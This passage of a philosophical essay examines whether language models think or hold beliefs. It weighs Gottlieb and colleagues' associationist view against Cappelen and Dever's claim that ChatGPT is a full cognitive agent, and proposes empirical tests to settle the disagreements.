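Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the last case is a response to a reason, though it looks like one. A fact can't be your reason for doing something unless you believe it, and they hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. A conversation doesn't change those weights, so the user's message can't give the model a new belief. They conclude that if language models think, they probably do so only by association. They leave open whether the models have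 any mental states.

The claim about chatting is the weakest part of Gottlieb and colleagues' argument. When a woman multiplies 47 by 36 in her head, she relies on the partial result 1,410 for a few seconds and then forgets it. It guides her reasoning without becoming a lasting belief. They count both passing judgements and standing beliefs as thoughts, so they would need to explain why a message can't produce a passing judgement in a model while its weights stay the same.

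Their account of training is also open to doubt, because how someone was taught doesn't show what they learned. A child who gets a sticker for every correct sum may still come to understand addition. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that what models learn within a conversation doesn't look much like association. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can answer that 4 goes with 9. Doubling 4 and adding one gives that answer, whereas a stored link between 4 and 9 would have to come from outside the examples.

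### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the much stronger view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans". They start from what people ordinarily say about it, for example, that it understands the question when asked for the capital of France, and answers it. They then argue that anything that understands a question knows what the words mean, and that anything that reliably gives right answers about a subject knows something about it and believes what it knows. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They leave consciousness out of the book because they find it too hard and doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

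Cappelen and Dever treat good answers as strong evidence of understanding, without claiming that understanding consists in giving them. They compare this to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife. He might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him. They argue that Searle's Chinese room similarly shows at most that good answers could mislead us. A sceptic would have to find something specific that understanding requires and language models lack.

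Most of the argument depends on the first step, that ChatGPT understands the question. To support it, Cappelen and Dever say that people are extremely good at detecting minds, with an accuracy they would put well above 99%. We rarely think that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one. But we built up this record on people, animals and household objects, not on machines trained on human writing. A skill can fail when the surroundings change. For example, some immigrants from Southeast Asia have died in Australia after mistaking death caps for an edible mushroom they knew from home.

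Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we may be detecting people rather than minds. They reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This suggests that we don't rely on body shape. But a novelist can decide that a talking cloud has a mind, so our being right about the cloud is little evidence that we are good at detecting minds.

People's judgements about language models also support only part of Cappelen and Dever's view. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, people readily credited the models with knowing and reasoning, but gave low ratings to a group of capacities that included beliefs, intentions and having thoughts. Cappelen and Dever could answer that anything that knows must also believe, so these people are inconsistent. But they would then be using a theory to correct the human judgements they treat as their best evidence.

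Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they argue that making mistakes doesn't show an absence of thought. GPT-3, an early model, solved about 1% of a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, while people solved 78%. A later version of ChatGPT gave a record time for crossing the English Channel on foot, 5 hours and 2 minutes. Some critics took such failures to show that the models had never been planning or answering. Cappelen and Dever imagine a third-grade boy who, when his teacher asks for the capital of Missouri, eagerly says that he flew on a helicopter yesterday. Nobody concludes from this that he has no thoughts. They also warn that a critic who relies on a low score may lose the argument when the next model comes out.

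The computer scientist Murray Shanahan was more cautious about words such as "knows" and "believes". Rapaport cites Shanahan's distinction between a language model, which is a mathematical model of how tokens follow one another in human text, and a system built around it, such as ChatGPT. Shanahan worried that people who apply these words to a model will also expect it to have the other abilities the words imply in humans, who share a world and can check what they say against it.

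Some readers took this to mean that a language model is nothing more than a next-word predictor. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of inference a fallacy, since a banknote is dyed cotton and linen but is also worth a hundred dollars. Shanahan has since said that he did not mean to be reductive and was concerned with how people use and misuse words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work. This clarifies his position more than it changes it, and leaves him and Cappelen and Dever with less to disagree about. They could still disagree about whether "knows" misleads users, which researchers could test by asking users what they expect of a system that "knows" things.

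### The disagreements without the word "think"

People could disagree about whether language models respond to reasons without using the words "think" or "thought". Stoljar and Zhang say that the models don't respond correctly to their evidence, while Cappelen and Dever say that they can reason about what to believe and do. To test this, researchers can change the correct answer to a problem while keeping its wording almost the same. Cappelen and Dever describe a version of the old puzzle about a farmer who has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river. In their version, the boat can carry everything at once. ChatGPT followed the familiar wording and gave the usual long series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not assume that it knew the puzzle, it followed the facts of the problem and put everything in the boat. Puzzles with invented words would be a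 stricter test, because a model could not rely on having seen those words together.

They could also disagree about whether models have stable beliefs. Cappelen and Dever report that GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% when the question named the mother and asked for her child. They suspect that people would also do worse in the second direction. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that anything that works by predicting the next word will inevitably give incoherent probabilities. For example, suppose a model gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Many people make similar mistakes,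 so falling short of the ideal does not show that a model has no beliefs. Better evidence would be whether it gives the same answer to differently worded questions in separate conversations and acts on that answer.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "belief". Cappelen and Dever say that if you tell ChatGPT who really wrote a book, it accepts the correction and updates its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues say that it can't have acquired a belief, because its weights haven't changed. Both sides can agree that the model gives the new answer for the rest of the conversation and may repeat the mistake in the next one. If they also agree about how the correction affects its other answers, they differ only over whether something so short-lived counts as a belief.

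The disagreement about association is easier to test. If a model has picked up the rule "double it and add one" from three examples, it should answer 96,427 when given 48,213. Stored links between pairs of numbers could hardly explain correct answers to hundreds of such questions. Researchers can also examine the model's internal states. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this type don't handle variables as formal logic does, but they add that even sentence-like states could trigger one another by mere association. An experimenter would therefore have to change the state that stands for a premise and see whether the conclusion changes as it should under the rule.

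If the results showed that language models only associate, Stoljar and Zhang could still say that the models don't think, and Gottlieb and colleagues could still say that they do. Their disagreement might then be only about the word, like the one over minimal and maximal thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves suspect that refusing to call association "thinking" comes close to a verbal dispute.

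But they also assume that a model's mental states, if it has any, are about the world, while Stoljar and Zhang hold that its evidence is only about tokens. Gottlieb and colleagues mention research on a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that matched the positions of the pieces, and when the researchers altered those states, its next moves changed to suit the altered board. This is evidence that training on sequences can produce more than a record of which token follows which. It is weaker evidence that a language model has states about Paris, because the moves in Othello determine the whole position, while sentences about Paris can be false.
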